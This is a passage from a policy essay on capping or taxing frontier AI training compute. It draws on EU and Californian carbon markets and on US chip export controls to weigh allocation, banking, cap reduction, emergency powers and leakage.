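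Futures would bring in banks and traders who don't train models, and a thin allowance market needs such participants. But compute users would still set the price they trade on, and at the frontier those users would be a few developers.

### Licences and agreements

With so few developers, a government could license each frontier run instead of creating a market. An official would decide whether the run may go ahead and on what conditions, and no developer could buy up its rivals' licences. Licensing would give up the gains from trade. In the invented market with a cap of 100, a badly wrong allocation lost a third of the market's value when the firms couldn't trade. But that loss came from dividing a total among firms, which officials wouldn't have to do if they set the same ceiling on the size of every run.

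Licences tend to protect the companies that already have them. An established developer may lobby for tests that cost €50 million, which it can easily afford but a newcomer can't. A government can limit this by publishing the licence conditions in advance and paying for the tests itself.

The developers could instead agree among themselves. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry should coordinate on the pace of progress, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he agreed that the frontier needed pacing. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. Meta has about a sixth of the compute in the table above, and if a developer of that size stayed out, the others might abandon an agreement for fear of losing the market to it.

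An agreement to slow down also resembles a cartel. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements in restraint of trade, and courts usually condemn a deal between competitors to limit output without considering whether it had benefits. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union contains a similar ban but allows exemptions. The racing labs in Gan's model would themselves prefer a slower common pace, which would make antitrust officials suspicious.

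Safety is a weak defence in American antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that cheap engineering was dangerous, but the court held that the Sherman Act doesn't allow defendants to argue that competition itself is unreasonable.

In 2013 Dutch power companies planned to close five old coal plants together as part of a national energy agreement. The competition authority objected that customers would pay more for electricity and that the closures wouldn't reduce carbon emissions, because other companies could use the plants' allowances under the EU's cap. The government then closed the plants by legislating a minimum efficiency standard.

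AI developers could take the same route and ask the government to impose the limit. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 also lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, which gives the companies a defence against competition lawsuits. Without a government limit or an approved agreement, developers face less legal risk if they share information about attacks or admit outside evaluators, because neither limits what anyone sells. Those measures might make each training run safer, but they wouldn't slow the race between developers.

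An agreement between American developers also does not bind anyone else. In Epoch AI's tests of cyber skills, the best model with published weights, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored as well as the leading closed models had six or seven months earlier. A pause much longer than that would let developers outside the agreement catch up. American licences have the same problem unless governments can also limit the chips that foreign developers buy.

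## What carbon markets show about sharing out, saving and cutting allowances

A government that capped training compute would have to decide who gets the allowances, whether firms may save them, and how fast to lower the cap. The EU has made all three decisions for carbon, some of them badly, and has revised them several times.

### Allowances for past users

When the EU's carbon market opened in 2005, governments gave firms at least 95% of the allowances free, mostly in proportion to their past emissions, a method known as grandfathering. Nobody had verified emissions data, so officials relied heavily on firms' own figures, and a firm that overstated its emissions got more allowances. The first verified reports, in April 2006, showed that firms had received about 4% more allowances than they needed for 2005, and this surplus set off the price crash described earlier. A compute regulator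 could avoid this mistake by making developers report their compute for a year, with independent checks, before issuing any allowances.

Power companies also made large profits from the free allowances. A power station that uses an allowance gives up the chance to sell it, so its owner treats the market price as a cost and passes it on to customers, even if the allowance was free. The company in the earlier example emits 100 million tonnes, receives 80 million free allowances and sells 200 million megawatt-hours. If an allowance costs €20, the price of electricity might rise by €10 a megawatt-hour, which brings in an extra €2 billion. The company spends €400 million on the 20 million allowances it lacks and keeps €1.6 billion. If it had to buy all 100 million, it would spend the whole €2 billion. Since 2013 most power companies in the EU have had to buy their allowances.

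Free training allowances would produce a profit in a different way, through weaker competition, because a cap limits how many firms can train a leading model. A developer pays for training before it sells anything, so the price of a training allowance doesn't affect the cost of answering one more question.

Suppose the cap is 10^27 FLOP a year and five developers each receive 2 × 10^26 because they used equal amounts in the past. At the €1 million per 10^24 FLOP used earlier, each receives allowances worth €200 million a year. A newcomer that wants to train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP has to buy €200 million of allowances. An established developer that uses its allowances gives up the €200 million it could get by selling them, so in theory the two face the same cost. But only the newcomer has to raise the money, and it has to buy from five firms that would rather not have another competitor.

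The EU reserves some free allowances for new plants, and a compute regulator could do the same for new AI developers. It would have to decide how large a training run each newcomer's allowances should cover. Officials can judge a new steelworks by the size of its furnace, but a start-up's plans are much harder to check.

Allocation by past use can also speed up the race before the cap begins. Suppose a government announces that next year's compute will determine each firm's share for the following five years. If the cap equals the five firms' total use, a developer that runs an extra 10^24 FLOP next year gains about 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP of allowances in each of the five years. Those allowances are worth €4 million, and the extra computation costs about €1 million. All five developers would therefore run their chips harder, and their shares would stay at a fifth each.

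A government can prevent this by choosing a base year that has already passed. In AI, however, shares go out of date quickly because developers are growing at different rates.

### Allowances by benchmark

Factories in the EU still receive free allowances, but officials now set the number with the benchmark formula that Bornstein and Bedi copied for AI. The benchmark for each product is the average emissions of the most efficient 10% of plants, according to Industriemagazin's *EU-Emissionshandel*. A steelworks that emits more than its benchmark has to buy allowances or cut its emissions.

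This works because the EU wants the steel and not the carbon dioxide. A benchmark for training compute would likewise need to be based on an output that officials want. If they used capability, they would give the most allowances to whoever built the most capable models, which are the ones they worry about. If they used compute itself, firms would earn more allowances by using more compute, which is also the flaw in Bornstein and Bedi's rule.

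A more efficient steelworks emits less for each tonne of steel, but a more efficient training method gets more capability out of each compute allowance. A benchmark that rewarded efficient training would therefore help developers get around the purpose of the cap.

Firms lobby hard over benchmarks as well. Industry and some governments objected after an update to the benchmarks reduced free allocation for 2026 to 2030. In November 2026 negotiators for the governments and the European Parliament agreed on about 121 million free allowances to soften the change, according to The Brussels Times' *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances*. Those are worth about €10 billion at the third-quarter price. By the European Commission's figures, the EU has given away allowances worth around €255 billion since 2013, nearly as much as the €270 billion it has raised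 by selling others.

The Commission now wants to require factories, from 2031, to invest the full value of their free allowances in cutting emissions in Europe. A factory would receive 80% of its allowances when officials approve its investment plan and the rest when it has carried out the plan. A compute regulator could similarly require developers to spend the value of their free allowances on safety. Inspectors would then have to decide which research counts as safety research, a weak point in any scheme that treats safety research differently.

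### Allowances by auction

An auction needs no base year or benchmark, and newcomers pay the same price as established developers. The EU auctions up to 57% of its allowances in the decade to 2030. For training compute, auctions seem clearly better than either kind of free allocation, but they need extra rules because there are so few bidders.

If a government offers 1,000 allowances, each covering 10^24 FLOP, and five developers each want 200, they don't need to outbid each other, so the price could fall to almost nothing. A minimum price prevents that. One rich developer could also buy every allowance. The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, which caps emissions from power stations in the north-eastern United States, prevents this by limiting each bidder to 25% of the allowances in an auction. The same rule for compute would guarantee at least four winners whenever the auction sold out.

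Auctions also give the treasury a reason to sell more allowances. S&P Global reports that after Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU decided to raise €20 billion for its energy plan, REPowerEU, by selling extra allowances. On the figures above, a compute auction would raise only €1 billion a year, too little to tempt most finance ministers. The temptation would be much greater under a scheme like Plan A, where permit sales fund a dividend to every adult.

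### Why carbon markets let firms save

In the EU's first trading period, firms generally couldn't save allowances from 2005 to 2007 for use in 2008 or later, so once traders knew there was a surplus, they had no reason to hold spare ones. By the end of 2007 these allowances cost almost nothing, while contracts for 2008 allowances traded at over €20.

Firms have been able to bank allowances since then. The 2009 recession started a much larger surplus, which reached over 2 billion allowances according to L24's *Parliament adopts CO2 market stability reserve*. The price fell below €10, but this time it didn't reach zero, because firms expected to need the allowances later. Allowances saved in years of low demand also keep the price down in years of high demand.

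Banking does little environmental harm, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does about as much damage whether a firm emits it in 2027 or in 2030. But it lets emissions in a given year exceed that year's cap. *Out of balance* (Graichen, Gores and colleagues, 2026), a study for the German research institute Öko-Institut, examines the EU reform proposed in July 2026. It estimates that emissions in 2040 could be twice that year's cap if firms gradually used their saved surplus and the extra allowances in the proposal.

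### Saving up for one large run

For training compute, it matters a great deal whether a firm spreads its allowances over several runs or uses them all in one. Suppose again that five firms each receive 2 × 10^26 FLOP a year. A firm that trains nothing for two years can then use three years' allowances on a single run of 6 × 10^26 FLOP without breaking the cap.

The table uses the same invented odds as the earlier training-run example, except that the largest run so far is 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The danger is equally likely to begin in each of the next three tenfold increases in training compute.

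| What the rules allow | Largest run one firm could make | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No saving and no trade | 2 × 10^26 | none |
| Saving for three years, no trade | 6 × 10^26 | 16% |
| Trade but no saving | 10^27 | 23% |
| Saving for three years and trade | 3 × 10^27 | 39% |

The total computation over the three years is the same in every row. In the last two rows, one firm buys all its rivals' allowances. The rivals might refuse to sell, but a developer convinced that scale would win the race could offer them a lot of money.

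Better training methods make saving compute allowances even more attractive, because each saved FLOP can achieve more later, whereas a saved carbon allowance still covers only one tonne. If efficiency triples each year, which is among the slower estimates, a FLOP in the third year achieves as much as nine in the first. The run of 6 × 10^26 FLOP would then be equivalent to 27 of the runs a firm could make in the first year.

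A developer that trains nothing for two years falls behind and loses customers and staff, so most developers would probably save only part of their allocation. The greater worry is a developer with other income and a strong belief in scale, and several of the largest developers belong to companies with other businesses.

### Expiry dates

Giving allowances an expiry date works only if the government also limits how many allowances one firm can hold. Expiry after a year would remove the problems in the second and fourth rows of the table, but not the one in the third.

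Even if allowances expire each year, a developer can use two years' allowances, or 4 × 10^26 FLOP, on a run that starts in October and ends in March, unless the rules count the whole run against a single year.

The price would also fall as it did in 2007. Each autumn, developers with allowances left over would sell them for whatever they could get or use them on runs they would otherwise have skipped. Longer lives or staggered expiry dates would make this less severe but allow more saving. If allowances lasted three years, the run of 6 × 10^26 FLOP would be possible again.

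### A ceiling on each run

A ceiling on the size of each run removes the danger more directly. If no run may exceed 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a firm with three years' allowances can make three runs of that size but cannot combine them into one larger run. Saving allowances then does little harm, and a government could allow it for a year or two to keep the price steady.

American sulphur law worked in a similar way. Power companies could trade sulphur allowances across the country under a national cap on total emissions, but a company with plenty of allowances still had to obey the local limits that kept concentrations down around each power station.

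Developers would try to get around a ceiling by splitting a run. They could train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, stop, and then continue training the same weights under a new name. The ceiling therefore has to cover all the compute that went into a model, including the compute used to train the earlier models it builds on, and somebody has to keep records of that total.

Because the ceiling already rules out a record-sized run, the cap does nothing more to prevent one. In the example, the cap still limits the industry to five runs of the largest size each year. That limit matters because misuse becomes more likely as more firms hold dangerous models.

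### How the EU lowers its cap

Each year the EU lowers its cap by a percentage of a fixed baseline, calculated from the allowances governments issued for 2008 to 2012. Officials call this percentage the linear reduction factor. Because the baseline is fixed, the EU removes the same number of allowances each year, and the cap falls in a straight line.

| Years | Yearly cut, as a share of the baseline |
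|---|---|
| 2013–2020 | 1.74% |
| 2021–2023 | 2.2% |
| 2024–2027 | 4.3% |
| 2028–2030 | 4.4% |
| 2031–2035, proposed | 3.7% |
| 2036–2040, proposed | 1.7% |

If the EU kept to 4.4%, the cap would reach zero around 2040. The Commission considers this stricter than EU climate law requires, and in July 2026 it proposed the lower figures for after 2030. Graichen and colleagues calculate that under those figures the cap would reach almost zero in about 2048. They want to keep 4.4% until at least 2035 because they expect supply in the 2030s to be well above demand.

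The EU can tighten a cap as well as loosen it. It more than doubled the factor within a few years, as the table shows, but each change took a new law. The latest revision was still under negotiation in November 2026, when a leaked compromise went further in protecting industry from carbon costs, according to Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026).

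### The Market Stability Reserve

The EU also has a Market Stability Reserve, which changes the supply of allowances without a new law each time. It takes allowances out of future auctions when firms hold too many and returns some when they hold too few. Under the rules in force in 2026, it starts withdrawing allowances when the surplus passes 833 million and releases 100 million when the surplus falls below 400 million.

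The reserve takes in 24% of the surplus or the amount above 833 million allowances, whichever is smaller. At the end of 2025 the surplus was 1,023 million. 24% of that was about 246 million, but the amount above 833 million was only 190.5 million. The EU is therefore withdrawing 190.5 million allowances over the twelve months from September 2026. That is 85 million fewer than the year before, according to Carbon Pulse's *EU’s Market Stability Reserve to withdraw another 190.5 mln allowances from ETS* (2026).

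The EU then cancels any allowances the reserve holds above 400 million. According to WAM's *EU reinforces stability, predictability of its carbon market* (2026), it had cancelled 3.2 billion by the end of 2024. That is roughly three years of emissions at today's level. The reserve has dealt with a large surplus, but slowly. The surplus began to build up in 2009, and the EU agreed on the reserve in 2015, when the price was well below €10 (Budín, *EU ETS allowance surplus falls, but over 190 million to be withdrawn*, 2026). The reserve began operating in 2019.

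The reserve now operates automatically, but it still reacts late. Officials measure the surplus on 31 December, publish it around the start of June, and withdraw allowances from September to the following August, 8 to 20 months after the measurement. If training efficiency triples every year, it roughly doubles in 8 months and rises sixfold in 20, so a compute reserve on the same timetable would always be responding to an outdated surplus.

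Changing the reserve's own rules takes almost as long. In 2026 EU leaders worried about energy prices, and on 1 April the Commission proposed to stop cancelling allowances. Governments agreed on their negotiating position on 23 September (Council of the EU, *Marktstabilitätsreserve*, 2026). On 20 October they and Parliament's negotiators agreed to keep cancellation but raise the limit from 400 million to 700 million allowances (The Brussels Times, *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool*). Parliament approved the deal on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, and governments still had to adopt it formally (Adnkronos, *Ets, l'Europarlamento cambia le regole del mercato della CO₂*). Agreeing on the new limit took nearly eight months, even though most of those involved wanted to move quickly.

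### California's floor and ceiling

California limits the price directly. It set a minimum price of $10 a ton for its first auctions in 2012 and has raised it every year by 5% plus inflation. Since 2021 the state has also promised to sell firms as many allowances as they need at a maximum price, which started at $65.

Borenstein, Bushnell and colleagues (2019), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, used information available before California's carbon market opened to estimate where the price was likely to settle. They found that the state's emissions without a carbon price were very uncertain, and so were the cuts that other policies, such as clean electricity rules, would bring. Together these uncertainties were much larger than any cut firms would make in response to a politically acceptable price, so the price was very likely to end up at the floor or the ceiling.

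Suppose the cap is 100 and emissions without a carbon price are equally likely to be anywhere from 80 to 120. Raising the price from the floor to the ceiling makes firms cut only 5. If emissions would have been below 100, the cap has no effect and the price sits at the floor. If they would have been above 105, the price hits the ceiling and emissions still exceed the cap. The market sets the price only if they would have been between 100 and 105, a one-in-eight chance.

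The price did fall to the floor. In May 2016 the state sold only about a tenth of that year's allowances on offer. Borenstein and colleagues expect similar results in other carbon markets.

Demand for training compute is even less certain, and it grows faster than it responds to price. A charge of €1 million per 10^24 FLOP would roughly double the cost of compute. Even if that halved a developer's use, a developer whose use was growing fourfold a year would be back to its original level in six months. A compute price with a floor and a ceiling would therefore be at one or the other most of the time. The scheme would work like a small tax at the floor, while at the ceiling the government would sell allowances to anyone who asked, so the cap would no longer limit compute use.

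The EU's second carbon market, which will cover heating and road fuel from 2028, has a softer price ceiling. If the price rises above €45 (in 2020 prices), the reserve releases 40 million allowances, twice as many as originally planned, according to The Brussels Times' *EU reshapes carbon market rules with stricter controls ahead of 2028 launch* (2026). Because the release is limited, the price can still go higher. This type of ceiling suits compute better, since the government knows in advance the most allowances it might have to add. But it can't remove allowances, which a safety regulator needs to do when a dangerous technology spreads faster than expected.

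### A cap that has to shrink by two-thirds a year

If training efficiency triples every year, a fixed cap on FLOP permits nine times as much effective compute (the compute today's methods would need to get the same result) after two years. To keep effective compute steady, the government would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year.

| Year | Effective compute under a fixed cap of 10^27 FLOP | Cap that keeps effective compute steady | One firm's fifth of that cap |
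|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10^27 | 10^27 | 2 × 10^26 |
| After 1 year | 3 × 10^27 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 6.7 × 10^25 |
| After 2 years | 9 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 2.2 × 10^25 |
| After 3 years | 2.7 × 10^28 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 7.4 × 10^24 |

After three years, each firm's allocation would be below the EU's legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Any ceiling on the size of a run would have to fall at the same rate.

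Efficiency estimates are so uncertain that even this schedule could be far off. If officials plan for threefold gains a year and the true figure is sixfold, effective compute quadruples in two years. If the true figure is twofold, effective compute falls by more than half, and the cap blocks training that the government meant to allow.

If a government delays a cut in a compute cap by a year, the cap becomes three times looser, so developers could get a looser cap just by prolonging the discussion. Delay does less harm to the EU's carbon cap, because the old cap keeps falling until a new law passes and a tonne of emissions still warms the planet as much as before.

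### Who could cut it fast enough

A legislature couldn't vote on every cut, because efficiency would more than double in the eight months the EU needed to change one number in its reserve. An agency could act faster, much as a central bank changes interest rates. To shrink the cap by two-thirds a year, it would have to make a cut of about 24% every quarter. California already leaves the details of its cap to an agency, the Air Resources Board, within limits set by state law.

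An agency that had to justify a 24% cut four times a year would face lawsuits and angry developers every time. It would be easier to write the annual two-thirds cut into law, as the EU does with its reduction factor, and let the agency slow it down if evidence showed that efficiency was rising more slowly than expected. Delays by the agency would then leave the cap too tight instead of too loose, and developers would lose valuable training whenever it was slow to recognise that progress had stalled.

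The agency would also need to measure efficiency itself. Each quarter, it could estimate efficiency from the least compute any developer used to reach a fixed score on a set of tests. Developers would have to share training records that they now keep secret, and some would tune their models to the tests or hide their best methods. Secret tests and audits would help, but the measurement would still cover only the skills the agency thought to test.

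A government can make frequent cuts less disruptive by issuing allowances for only a short period ahead. A large training run may take about 100 days, so developers don't need a five-year supply to know that they can finish a run they have started. Firms in carbon markets want longer certainty because a steelworks lasts for decades.

### What firms would pay if they expected cuts

A compute cap that shrinks by two-thirds a year can't safely allow much saving. Suppose everyone expects the cap to fall at that rate and demand for effective compute to stay the same. The price of an allowance per FLOP should then triple every year, because each FLOP does three times as much. An allowance that costs €1 million now would be worth €9 million in two years, so if firms can save allowances, nobody would sell one for €1 million today. Most firms would keep theirs, the price would jump at once, and the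 savings would build up into a hoard large enough for a record-sized run.

Firms would also have to guess whether the government would go through with the cuts. An allowance might be worth €3 million next year if the cut goes ahead, but €1 million if lobbying stops it. If firms think the two outcomes are equally likely, then at 10% interest a saved allowance is worth about €1.8 million today. When the government decides, the price would rise or fall by half. In a market with few firms, those doing the lobbying would know more than anyone else about its progress and could trade on that knowledge.

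The EU's experience shows that promises to keep a parameter fixed are unreliable. In March 2023 the European Parliament voted to keep the reserve's 24% intake rate until the end of 2030 so that the market would be predictable (European Parliament, 2023). Three years later the Commission proposed to halve the rate from 2028 and to slow the fall of the cap after 2030. On the day of the proposal, the carbon price rose by more than 2% and then steadied, with December allowances at €79.11, according to S&P Global. A looser cap should lower the price, so traders had probably already priced in changes at least as loose as these.

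### An emergency power to cancel

Quarterly cuts and a fixed schedule would both be too slow if someone discovered a method that made training ten times cheaper overnight, or if a model caused a serious accident. The government might then want to cancel allowances that firms already hold.

The EU cancelled 3.2 billion allowances from its own reserve, which isn't a real precedent for cancelling allowances that firms hold. The US Clean Air Act comes closer, because it describes a sulphur allowance as a limited authorisation to emit, not as property, and keeps the government's right to limit or end it. A compute law would need the same wording from the start, since firms that had paid for allowances would otherwise sue for their value.

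A government can also reduce what each allowance covers. In 2005 the US Environmental Protection Agency decided that power stations in the eastern states would have to hand in two sulphur allowances per ton, instead of one, when using allowances issued for 2010 to 2014. Allowances saved from earlier years would still cover a full ton each. A court found the rule unlawful in 2008.

For compute, the government could triple the number of allowances needed per FLOP each year, which is equivalent to cutting the cap by two-thirds. Unlike the sulphur rule, this should also apply to allowances firms have already saved. The firm that saved for three years could then run only 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which would do the work of three first-year runs instead of 27. In an emergency, officials could raise the number overnight, and a thousandfold increase would stop almost all large training.

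Developers who saw an emergency order coming would rush to start runs before it took effect, so the order would have to cover runs already in progress. To prevent a government from using the power to favour one developer over another, the law would have to name the official who can use it and set a date on which it lapses unless the legislature renews it.

Compensation would make the power easier to use and to defend in court. At €1 million per 10^24 FLOP, buying back a full year's allowances of 10^27 FLOP would cost €1 billion. A developer stopped halfway through a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP would also have spent about €100 million on computing. Governments can afford both sums. But if the price of allowances had tripled every year for three years, buying back the same number at the market price would cost €27 billion, so governments should refund what each firm paid instead.

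## What chip export controls and fees show about restricting compute

No government has yet taxed or capped compute to make AI safer. The closest thing to a trial is the US effort since 2022 to keep advanced AI chips from Chinese companies, which has included a limit on quantities, a percentage fee and a cap on rented computing power.

But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls for the US Commerce Department, wants to stop China from buying or making the chips that BIS calls critical for military advantage. American developers, who train most of the leading models, can buy all the chips they can afford. The controls can therefore show how companies behave when a government makes compute scarce, but not whether limiting compute reduces danger.

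### Four years of changing rules

The first rules, in October 2022, covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia then designed versions for China with slower links. In October 2023 BIS replaced the link-speed test with a test of performance density, a chip's computing speed relative to its area. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop resale, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit the new limits. Chip makers would probably also design around a compute levy that began at a technical threshold.

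In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which was much closer to a cap. *Navigating New US AI Controls* (Hughes Hubbard & Reed, 2025) called it a global rationing system. Close allies could buy chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other embargoed countries could buy none. Dozens of other countries, including India, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, each had a national limit on the total computing power of their chips, and their companies would have had to race one another for a share. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). As a result, the only national compute cap ever written into law produced no evidence about how such a cap works.

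The rules for China itself changed repeatedly over the next year and a half.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The US restricts sales of the H20 |
| July 2025 | It starts to license some buyers |
| August 2025 | It announces that it will take 15% of the proceeds |
| December 2025 | President Trump allows sales of the faster H200, for a 25% fee |
| January 2026 | BIS reviews H200 exports case by case and limits their number, and a 25% import duty takes effect |
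| November 2026 | BIS requires licences for renting large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, and Nvidia stops shipping licensed chips to China |

### The 25% fee

Nvidia said in late August 2025 that the government had published no regulation to put the 15% fee into effect (Fortune, 2025). H20 sales were only about $50 million in the following quarter, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call, so a 15% share would have been about $7.5 million.

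The fee also had a legal problem, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The government got around this by turning the fee into a tax on imports, as HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips* describes. Chips made in Taiwan for Chinese customers must first go to the United States for testing, where the government taxes them at 25% on arrival before they continue to China.

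The legal basis for the duty is Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and public bodies. It also rules out drawback, the refund importers can normally claim when they re-export goods. The duty therefore falls almost entirely on chips that are re-exported. A safety levy would need nearly the opposite exemptions, since the largest training runs take place in American data centres.

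Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the three months to 25 October 2026, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The 25% duty on those sales would be at most $600 million, and less if customs valued the chips below their final price. The sales made up about 2% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that quarter. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. The duty has no end date, but Nvidia now sends China almost no chips that are subject to it.

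Quantity limits seem to have mattered much more than the fee. BIS capped shipments to China and Macau at half the number sold to American customers. Beijing, which wants its companies to rely on Chinese chips, then held back most of the chips Washington allowed. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report based on unnamed sources.

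Chinese buyers would clearly have paid more than 25% extra. The same report gives an unofficial price of over 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. That is an increase of about $75,000 a chip. In a market with tradable allowances, scarcity like this would raise the price of allowances, and the treasury could collect the money by auctioning them. Here the money goes to whoever has a server to sell. The server price comes from one person, and shortages of memory and manufacturing capacity have also raised chip prices elsewhere, so the limits probably explain only part of the increase.

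### Buying early and smuggling

Chinese companies bought chips heavily when they expected tighter rules. The Financial Times reported orders worth about $5 billion in the summer of 2023, shortly before the second round of controls. The Information, a technology publication, reported H20 orders of at least $16 billion in the first three months of 2025, just before the April restriction. Not all of the 2025 orders were stockpiling, because demand for AI was also rising sharply after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a popular model. Still, a compute levy announced a year ahead would probably cause a rush to buy chips, and a levy that applied only to new chips would not cover those bought in the rush.

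Estimates of smuggling are very rough. In 2025 researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. At the middle figure, smuggling gave China a useful supply but far less than its companies wanted, which fits the high unofficial prices. Smuggling is less worrying for a levy than it sounds, because smugglers need a large price gap to justify the risk, and a 5% levy wouldn't create one.

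### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can also use American chips without importing any. In *ChinaTalk's EMERGENCY EDITION*, an interview from January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud services. He said that Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of it served Chinese companies.

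For years, Chinese companies could legally use advanced US chips remotely. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that selling computing capacity was a service outside its rules, because the seller sent the customer no hardware or software, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Under a rule of November 2026, a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company with a Chinese parent access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to a calculation reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

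The unit multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation, so it accounts for differences in precision that a simple FLOP count ignores. It measures the size of a cluster rather than the work done on it, so the rule is more like a ceiling on each training run than a cap on total compute. At full speed for 100 days, 750 H100s would perform about 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a little below the 10^25 threshold for the EU's strictest duties.

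The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the new rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. This forecast is the best indication of how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad. Nvidia's licensed sales to China were running at under $10 billion a year, so the forecast suggests that its sales to data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies were several times larger, though some of those data centres also serve other customers.

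Kress replied that the rule wouldn't affect Nvidia's revenue, because other customers were waiting for the chips. She has an interest in saying so, but if she is right, the rule changes who gets the compute and leaves the total about the same. When chip factories are already producing all they can, a levy in one country would have the same effect, because buyers elsewhere would take the chips.

### Efficiency, Chinese chips and the gap in capability

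DeepSeek is the usual example of a developer forced to innovate by export controls. It trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, a chip Nvidia made with slower links to satisfy the 2022 rules. By DeepSeek's account, the final run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at rental prices, excluding earlier research. Its engineers reserved some of each chip's processing units to manage traffic between chips, which partly made up for the slow links. This particular workaround was almost certainly a response to the controls.

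It is much harder to show that the controls made DeepSeek more efficient overall. The published estimates of algorithmic progress discussed earlier range from threefold to sixtyfold a year, and they include developers that had all the chips they wanted. Dario Amodei, who supports the controls and runs a competitor, argued in January 2025 that V3's cost was about what the trend predicted. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the company's main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Scarcity probably redirected its research, but its effect on overall efficiency is hard to isolate without a comparable company that had unlimited chips.

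The effect on Chinese chip production is just as hard to isolate. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, claimed that export restrictions had spurred Chinese innovation, as quoted in HotHardware's *NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Exports To China Finally Approved*, but he was trying to get the restrictions lifted. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* also says that Chinese firms worked harder on their own chips after 2022, and that Huawei's Ascend 910C has improved significantly but remains behind Nvidia's chips. However, China set up its state chip fund in 2014, long before the controls. The US has also restricted sales of the machines needed to make advanced chips, which holds down Chinese output. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In November 2026, three times that many H200s were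 in Hong Kong.

Epoch AI estimates that since 2023 the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, seven months corresponds to about a fivefold difference in effective compute. The controls may account for some of the gap. But followers usually lag even without controls, American developers have more money, and the data start after the first controls, so they can't show how large the gap was before.

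### Would a compute levy drive investment abroad?

These responses look like carbon leakage, but they came faster and probably went further. In a 2019 study of European manufacturing, Naegele and Zaklan found no evidence that the EU's carbon price had moved production abroad, although free allowances had protected the most exposed industries. Steel production is also slower to move because steelworks last for decades, while an AI developer can move its next training run by signing a new rental contract.

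Some opponents of a compute levy think it would send AI elsewhere. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that a tax would weaken American leadership and do little to slow AI worldwide. It points to companies looking at sites in Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates. But those companies were reacting to local opposition to data centres, not to a tax, and the paper doesn't estimate how much investment a tax would move.

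Better evidence comes from within the United States. Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, exempts their equipment from sales tax, which is about 6% in the north of the state. In 2019 the legislature's audit commission estimated that 90% of the investment by companies receiving the exemption would not have come to Virginia without it. That estimate covers companies choosing between similar American states. Moving to another country also involves new permits, unfamiliar law and sometimes an export licence.

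Sweden abolished a large discount on electricity tax for data centres in July 2023, yet less than a year later Microsoft announced a $3.2 billion investment there. The tax was small compared with the cost of the chips. A leading chip of 2022 uses about 1.3 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so even a tax of 4 cents per kilowatt-hour adds only about 5 cents to an hour of compute that rents for a few dollars.

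Access to power matters more than its price. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, largely because of their electricity use, and resumed limited approvals in 2022. Over the next few years Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, went from almost no data-centre capacity to hundreds of megawatts. Cheap land and Chinese demand for chips also helped, but the case suggests that a ban quickly moves construction to a neighbour when that neighbour has spare power.

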